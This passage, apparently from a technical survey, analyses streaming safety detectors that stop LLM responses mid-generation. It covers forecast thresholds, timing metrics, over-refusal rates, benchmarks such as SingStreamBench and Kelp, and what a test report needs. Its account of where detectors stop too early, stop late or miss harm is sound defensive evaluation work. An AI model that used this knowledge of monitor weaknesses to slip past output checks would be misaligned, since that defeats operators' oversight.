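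The next table shows how the second check affects responses from two writing models. The first pair of figures is the average share of sensitive but harmless requests that GPT-5 judged unanswered, and the second pair is the average share of jailbreaks that succeeded.

| Writing model | Wrongly refused, without the check | With it | Successful attacks, without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
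| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 6.4% |

The check removed most of the wrong refusals for GPT-4o and more than half for DeepSeek-R1, with almost no effect on attacks. Because the check can only cancel stops, it can't prevent additional attacks, so DeepSeek-R1's small improvement against attacks is probably random variation.

FreoStream bases its verdict on one predicted future and doesn't give a probability. If 40% of continuations are harmful, its single summary may describe a harmful one or a harmless one. The check also takes time, because the second model can write up to 1,024 tokens before reaching a verdict. The writing model continues during the check, so total running time hardly increases, but an unsafe response also continues. At the pesticide example's speed of 20 tokens per second, the user would see another 40 tokens during a two-second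 check unless the application held them back.

### Should a gate stop text that is still safe?

A gate that shows each token as soon as it is generated can act before the user reads anything harmful only by forecasting the harm. Forecast targets are also easier to produce than onset labels, because a judge can label a finished response without deciding at which sentence it became harmful.

The main objection to forecasting is that the gate can stop text that breaks no rule. Two users could receive the same two harmless sentences about pesticides, and the gate would stop only one response because that user's request made a harmful ending more likely. Some of the responses it stopped would have stayed safe to the end.

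How high the forecast should be before the gate acts depends on what happens if the gate waits. For a prefix that is still safe, the earlier cost formula applies to the forecast f, with the cost of a miss replaced by W, the expected cost of waiting if the response does become unsafe. The gate should stop when

f ≥ C_false / (C_false + W).

If nothing will check the response again, W is the full harm of a miss, and the threshold is still 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false stop. But suppose a present-risk detector is also running, it catches 95% of responses that turn unsafe, and the harmful tokens shown before each catch do as much harm as one false stop. W is then 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.4, and the threshold rises to 0.42. If the application also holds each sentence until it has been checked, the caught responses do no harm, so W falls to 0.45 and the threshold rises to 0.69.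 (The calculation leaves out the present-risk detector's own false stops, which would lower these thresholds somewhat.) Forecasts are therefore most useful to an operator who displays text immediately or has a poor present-risk detector.

A forecast also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the model's logits before the model chooses each token. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Suppose the pesticide response reaches a word where, at a temperature of 1, the model turns to harmful instructions with probability 0.2 and to safe storage with probability 0.8. *ProbGuard* used this temperature for its continuations. At 0.7, the setting Kavumba and colleagues used, the probability of harmful instructions falls to 0.12, and at a temperature near 0 it is almost zero. The text so far is identical in all three cases, and so is its present risk. An operator who changes the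 temperature, updates the writing model or rewrites its standing instructions has to recalibrate the forecast even if the safety policy stays the same.

When the forecast is high, the gate could also hold the next sentence for a check or send the response to a larger detector, and stop the response only when the text itself becomes unsafe. If a held sentence fails the check, the application can discard it and have the model continue again from the last safe prefix. At a forecast of 0.25, one new attempt would stay safe three times out of four, and the user would still get an answer.

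An operator who stops responses on forecasts has to check those forecasts by privately completing many of the stopped responses, with the live model and settings, and comparing the share that end unsafely with the average forecast. Completing a single response can't show whether stopping it was justified, because a response with a forecast of 0.6 may end harmlessly even if the forecast was right.

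## Testing whether a detector stops at the right moment

An F1 score for whole responses measures whether a detector stopped the right responses, but not when it stopped them. A detector therefore gets a perfect score if it stops every eventually unsafe response at the first token and leaves every safe one alone. In some test sets, every dangerous request led to an unsafe response and every harmless request to a safe one, so a detector could do this by recognising dangerous requests, without reading the responses. In live traffic, the same detector would also stop every response that refuses a dangerous request.

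### Measures of timing

To measure timing, a developer runs the gate over complete responses that have onset labels. The results should include the detection delay, the token-level AUC, the share of unsafe responses that the gate stops too early, the share that it misses, and the share of safe responses that it stops. They should also include the unsafe text shown, which is the number of unsafe tokens that reach the user. This number equals the delay if the application displays every token immediately. When the gate misses a response, all of that response's unsafe tokens count.

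Suppose a test consists of the 100-token pesticide response, with its onset at token 41, and a harmless 100-token answer to a gardening question. Three detectors give every token a score of either 0.1 or 0.9, and the gate stops a response when a score reaches 0.5. The "early" detector bases its scores only on the request, so it gives 0.9 to every token of the pesticide response. The "close" detector switches from 0.1 to 0.9 at token 49, and the "late" one at token 81. All three give 0.1 to every token of the gardening answer.

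| | Early | Close | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token at which the gate stops | 1 | 49 | 81 |
| Response-level F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Premature stop rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection delay | none | 8 tokens | 40 tokens |
| Unsafe tokens shown | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False stop rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Token-level AUC, pesticide response only | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Token-level AUC, both responses | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

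The early detector scores best on the amount of unsafe text shown, but it also withholds 40 harmless tokens. Within the pesticide response, its token-level AUC is 0.50, no better than chance, because it gives every token the same score. Adding the gardening answer raises its AUC to 0.86, since 100 of the 140 safe tokens now come from a response to a harmless request. The early detector then beats the late one, even though only the late one reacts to what the model writes.

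If the developer makes the test set harder by adding a 100-token refusal of the pesticide request, the early detector stops the refusal too. Its F1 falls to 0.67 and its token-level AUC to 0.71, while the other two detectors' results stay the same if they score the refusal 0.1.

Average delay can also mislead because it leaves out misses. Suppose a gate runs on ten responses like this one. It stops nine of them five tokens after the onset and misses the tenth, so users see all 60 of its unsafe tokens. The average delay is five tokens, but users see an average of (9 × 5 + 60) / 10 = 10.5 unsafe tokens per response. Counting premature stops as negative delays is even more misleading, because a stop 40 tokens early and another 40 tokens late would average to a delay of zero.

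### When most onsets come early

Harmful words are spread roughly evenly across FineHarm's responses, but the first one in a response usually comes early. Onsets also usually come early in most safety datasets. *SingProbe Technical Report* calls this tendency toward early onsets positional bias.

When unsafe content starts early in the test responses, a detector that judges only the request looks good at finding where it starts. Suppose a test has equal numbers of unsafe and safe responses, all 500 tokens long, and dangerous requests always lead to unsafe responses. If every onset is at token 21, only 20 of every 520 safe tokens come from unsafe responses. The detector's token-level AUC is then (20 × 0.5 + 500) / 520, or 0.98. If every onset is at token 251, the AUC falls to 0.83.

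The delay test in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has this weakness. It uses the 813 ordinary responses and the 569 responses with reasoning in which people marked the onset sentence. The first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the marked sentence in nearly 86% of the ordinary responses. It detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of the responses with reasoning. The Qwen Team attributes the difference to the informal, loosely structured text of the reasoning.

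Because 91% of the ordinary responses have their onset in the first sentence, a detector could exceed the 86.0% figure for landing in the right sentence by flagging the first token of every response.

Kavumba and colleagues ran their own timing test on the same 813 responses. They count a stop as on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, and late if it comes afterwards. They chose the end of the sentence because unsafe sentences usually open with a few neutral words. The last three rows of the table are versions of StreamGuard that share a base model but differ in how they combine the 16 judgments of each prefix's continuations into a training target. The last column gives false positives on harmless XSTest responses.

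| Detector | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 8B, average judgment | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard 8B, highest judgment | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard 8B, lowest judgment | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

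Moving from the lowest judgment to the highest raises the on-time rate by more than 12 points, but it also raises the false positive rate from 4.1% to 6.8%. Much of one detector's lead over another in on-time stops may therefore come from stopping more responses overall. A fair comparison would first set each detector's threshold so that all have the same false positive rate.

A detector with fewer misses can also have more late stops. The 1-billion-parameter StreamGuard built on Gemma missed 3.5% of responses and stopped 4.2% late, while the Llama version of the same size missed 5.5% and stopped 1.6% late. The Gemma version therefore caught more responses overall but stopped slightly fewer on time.

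The on-time rate includes premature stops, whereas the 86.0% in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers only stops inside the marked sentence. The difference gives a rough estimate of how often Qwen3Guard-Stream stops prematurely. Kavumba and colleagues measured on-time rates of 87.9% to 91.0% across the detector's three sizes and two modes, about two to five points higher than the report's figure. If the two tests are comparable, the detector stopped prematurely on roughly 15 to 41 of the 813 responses. Only about 73 responses have an onset after the first sentence, so it may have stopped between a fifth and a half of those too early.

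### SingStreamBench's six tiers

The Sing Team built SingStreamBench to include more late onsets and more safe responses that resemble unsafe ones. The team modified examples from existing datasets, including BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuard, to create six tiers.

| Tier | Request | Response | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | original | ordinary mistakes, for comparison |
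| 1 | unsafe | refusal | reacting to the request |
| 2 | original | safe opening, safe ending | reacting to an opening that could lead to harm |
| 3 | original | background or a disclaimer, then the unsafe response | stopping at the background, or detecting the harm late because of it |
| 4 | background text, then the original request | original unsafe response | losing track of the response after a long request |
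| 5 | one unsafe question with one to three safe ones | safe text, then unsafe text | both kinds of confusion at once |

In the pesticide example, a refusal belongs in tier 1, and the first two sentences followed by advice on safe storage belong in tier 2. For tier 5, the user might also ask for a breakfast recipe, which the model would provide before turning to pesticides. The early detector from the first example would wrongly stop the tier 1 and tier 2 responses and stop the tier 5 response during the recipe.

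The next table gives the results on the manually verified core set, the larger set and FineHarm for two sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode and for SingProbe on two writing models.

| Detector | Response-level AUC, core | Token-level AUC, core | Token-level AUC, larger set | Token-level AUC, FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
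| SingProbe on Ling-3.0-tiny | 0.994 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.957 |
| SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

All four detectors have nearly the same token-level scores on FineHarm. On SingStreamBench's core set, the larger Qwen detector ranks a safe token above an unsafe one in 13.2% of pairs, compared with 4.0% for SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash. A test with early onsets could easily have failed to show such a difference.

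The comparison probably favors SingProbe, because the same team made both the probe and the benchmark. Kimi-K2.6 located the onsets in SingStreamBench and also helped label SingProbe's training data, so the probe may have learned to classify text as unsafe the way Kimi does. The training data also pairs unsafe requests with refusals, as tier 1 does. Even the Sing Team's probe trained with the simple uniform loss reached 0.918 on the core set, ahead of both Qwen detectors. Much of SingProbe's lead must therefore come from something other than its special loss, such as the training data or the writing model's activations.

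In the Sing Team's tier 3 samples, one model writes the background and the original response follows it, so the style may change exactly where the harm begins. A detector could also find the onset by reacting to that change instead of the content. Testing detectors on responses that one model wrote from beginning to end, with onsets at different positions, would show whether the style change matters.

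The main results combine all six tiers. If the core set's 210 samples are split evenly, each tier has only 35, and a measured error rate of 10% in one tier would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The larger set, with 2,428 samples, is better for comparing tiers, although people have verified less of it. AUC doesn't show when a particular gate would stop a response. To find that out, a developer has to choose a threshold and measure premature stops and delays.

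### Do detectors stop too early?

Fang and colleagues compared where detectors stopped with human-marked onsets in 300 responses from their benchmarks. They chose responses with unsafe parts that were easy to locate. Annotators marked every token with explicitly risky content, and the first marked token was the onset. For each detector, they divided the position of the stop by the length of the response, so a stop at token 49 of 100 becomes 0.49, and plotted the distribution of these values.

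Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor stopped systematically earlier than the onsets. NExT-Guard's stops had nearly the same distribution as the onsets. Fang and colleagues suggest that the two trained detectors had overfitted to keywords and reacted to suspicious words before the model had written anything unsafe.

NExT-Guard's result is weaker than it looks, because two distributions can match even if every stop is in the wrong place. Suppose one response has its onset at 0.2 and another at 0.6. A detector that stops the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.2 matches the distribution of onsets exactly, but it stops the first far too late and the second far too early. Subtracting the onset from the stop within each response would avoid this problem.

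The early stops of the other two detectors are harder to dismiss, but how early they stop depends on their settings. Raising a detector's threshold generally makes it stop later. The Streaming Content Monitor's gate can also be set to require one to ten flagged tokens, and it stops earliest when it requires only one. How early a stop appears also depends on how the onset is defined, because annotators who mark only explicit content will place the onset later than those who also count a heading that introduces harmful instructions.

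Another, more favourable explanation for early stops is that a forecaster is supposed to act before the harm appears. This fits the Streaming Content Monitor better than Qwen3Guard-Stream. Li and colleagues wanted their monitor to predict harmful behaviour as early as possible, and they describe its score as covering text that the model may still write. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on labels that mark everything before the onset as safe, so its early stops are errors by that standard.

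A detector that stops unsafe responses early may be a good forecaster, or it may be overreacting to keywords. To tell which, the developer also has to know how other responses with similar openings would have continued. Suppose two detectors each stop 100 responses before any harm appears. If 80 of the responses stopped by the first detector would have become unsafe, but only 20 of those stopped by the second, the first is a much better forecaster. A test set that contains only unsafe responses would hide this difference, because every early stop in it would count as correct.

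Tier 2 of SingStreamBench doesn't solve this problem, because its safe endings are included by design. If the test includes one safe and one unsafe ending for an opening, any detector that stops during the opening makes one false stop and one premature stop. The result is the same whether the live model would finish that opening harmfully 90% or 5% of the time. This is a fair test of present risk, but testing a forecaster requires continuations in the proportions the live model produces.

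### Testing on the monitored model's own responses

Most safety datasets contain responses from older models or text written by people. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that developers often test probes by feeding such text through the monitored model. The probe then reads the activations the model produces while processing text it didn't write. These can differ from the activations it produces when generating its own text.

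StreamGuardBench, the collection used to train and test Kelp, avoids this problem because the monitored models write the responses. Five of its ten models also accept images, and the prompts come from two text datasets (WildGuard and S-Eval) and two image datasets (MMSafetyBench and FigStep). Each model writes its responses with random sampling switched off, so another developer can reproduce them. But deployed models usually sample at random and may generate unsafe responses that this setting never produces.

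StreamGuardBench labels only whole responses, so it can't measure premature stops or delay. Its streaming F1 does count a false positive if any token in a safe response triggers the detector. The next table shows how three earlier probes and Kelp performed on the image datasets.

| Probe | MMSafetyBench, at the last token | MMSafetyBench, streaming | FigStep, at the last token | FigStep, streaming |
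|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA:PLR | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| DSA:RTB | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| ShieldHead | 0.764 | 0.710 | 0.773 | 0.746 |
| Kelp | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.803 |

The three earlier probes have different designs, yet their streaming scores are almost identical on each dataset, most likely because they flagged nearly every response. If a share p of the responses is unsafe, a detector that flags everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Such a detector would score 0.746 if 59.5% of responses were unsafe, and 0.710 if 55% were. The probes' scores are only 0.06 to 0.09 below Kelp's, even though a gate that stops every response is useless. Reporting the false stop rate would have made this failure obvious.

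Li, Wu and colleagues also measured how many responses were still harmful after the gate acted. On WildGuard prompts, 16.5% of responses were harmful without a defence. Replacing every flagged response with a refusal cut this to 3.1% when Kelp checked only the finished response, and to 2.0% when any token could trigger a refusal. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten, fell from 7.74 to 7.69 with the finished-response check and to 7.66 with the token-level trigger. If a wrongly inserted refusal scores 1, wrongly refusing about 1.2% of answers would be enough to explain the larger drop.

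This measure is closer to what an operator cares about than F1, but it counts a flagged response as if the user saw none of it. Adding the average number of unsafe tokens shown would make the result more realistic.

### How many harmless responses are enough?

When false stops are rare, a small test will often find none. Suppose a developer runs a detector on 3,000 independent harmless responses and sees no false stops. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, zero false stops in n responses supports an upper limit of about 3/n at that confidence, so a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 responses with no false stops.

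Even a few false stops increase the sample needed considerably.

| False stops in the test | Responses needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The developer has to choose the sample size before the test. If they start with 3,000 responses and add more after each false stop until the result looks good enough, that is another form of repeated testing, and it gives the detector too many chances to pass. The responses must also be independent, because ten versions of the same recipe provide much less evidence than ten unrelated answers.

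Comparing two good detectors takes still more data. If their false stop rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a test with 20,000 responses each would produce about 10 and 20 false stops, a gap that could be due to chance. With 100,000 responses each, the test would produce about 50 and 100, and the difference would be clear.

A large sample doesn't help if the responses are too easy. The 0.06% false positive rate that the Sing Team measured for Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B is an average over five sets of ordinary questions. The detector flagged nothing on the two mathematics sets and the programming set, 0.02% on a set of science questions, and 0.28% on Dolly, a collection of general instructions. Leaving out mathematics and programming would raise the average to 0.15%, and adding more school arithmetic would lower it again, without any change to the detector.

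Testing on mathematics problems makes a detector look better than it is, because the answers contain almost nothing it could mistake for harm. False stops mostly happen near the boundary of the policy, in answers about medicines, crime or security. On XSTest's harmless responses, which resemble unsafe ones, the same detector had a false positive rate of 4.6%. If 2% of an operator's traffic were like XSTest and the rest like the five ordinary sets, the overall rate would be about 0.15%, and about three-fifths of the false stops would come from that 2%.

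Some apparent false stops may also be correct. The Sing Team notes that nobody has fully checked its ordinary datasets for unsafe material, so the real false positive rates could be slightly lower. When a test produces only five or ten stops, a person can easily read them all.

### A minimum test report

Timing and false stops depend on calibration at each point in the response, and a score that is well calibrated on average can still have large errors at some points. Suppose a developer tests a present-risk score on 1,000 responses, each at least 300 tokens long, and checks every response at the same three positions.

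| Position | Average score | Share already unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Token 20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Token 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Token 300 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| All positions together | 0.107 | 0.107 |

The overall averages match exactly, but the scores are four times too high at token 20 and much too low at token 300. A gate using them would tend to stop harmless openings and miss harm that appears late. The developer should count positions from the start of the response. Grouping prefixes by their distance from the onset doesn't work, because every prefix before the onset is safe by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated score would look too high there.

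A useful test report would contain at least the following information.

- **Set-up:** the safety policy, the event that the score predicts, the gate's rule and threshold, the writing model and its settings, and whether the application displays or holds unchecked text. The developer should choose the threshold on separate data.
- **Calibration by position:** a table like the one above, with reliability diagrams at early, middle and late positions. For a forecast, the last column should give the share of responses that end unsafe.
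- **False stops:** the number of complete harmless responses, the number stopped and the 95% upper limit on the rate, with separate results for ordinary traffic and sensitive subjects.
- **Outcomes for unsafe responses:** the shares that the gate stopped before the onset sentence, within it, after it and never, which should add up to 100%.
- **Delay and exposure:** the median delay, the delay that 90% of detected responses stay within, and the average number of unsafe tokens shown, including those in missed responses.
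- **Late onsets:** the same outcomes separately for onsets in the first sentence and later ones, next to the results of a simple detector that always stops at the first token.
- **Difficult safe responses:** false stops on refusals of dangerous requests, and on safe endings to openings that can also lead to harm.
- **Early stops by a forecaster:** the share of these responses that end unsafe when the live model privately completes them, compared with the average forecast at the moment of the stop.
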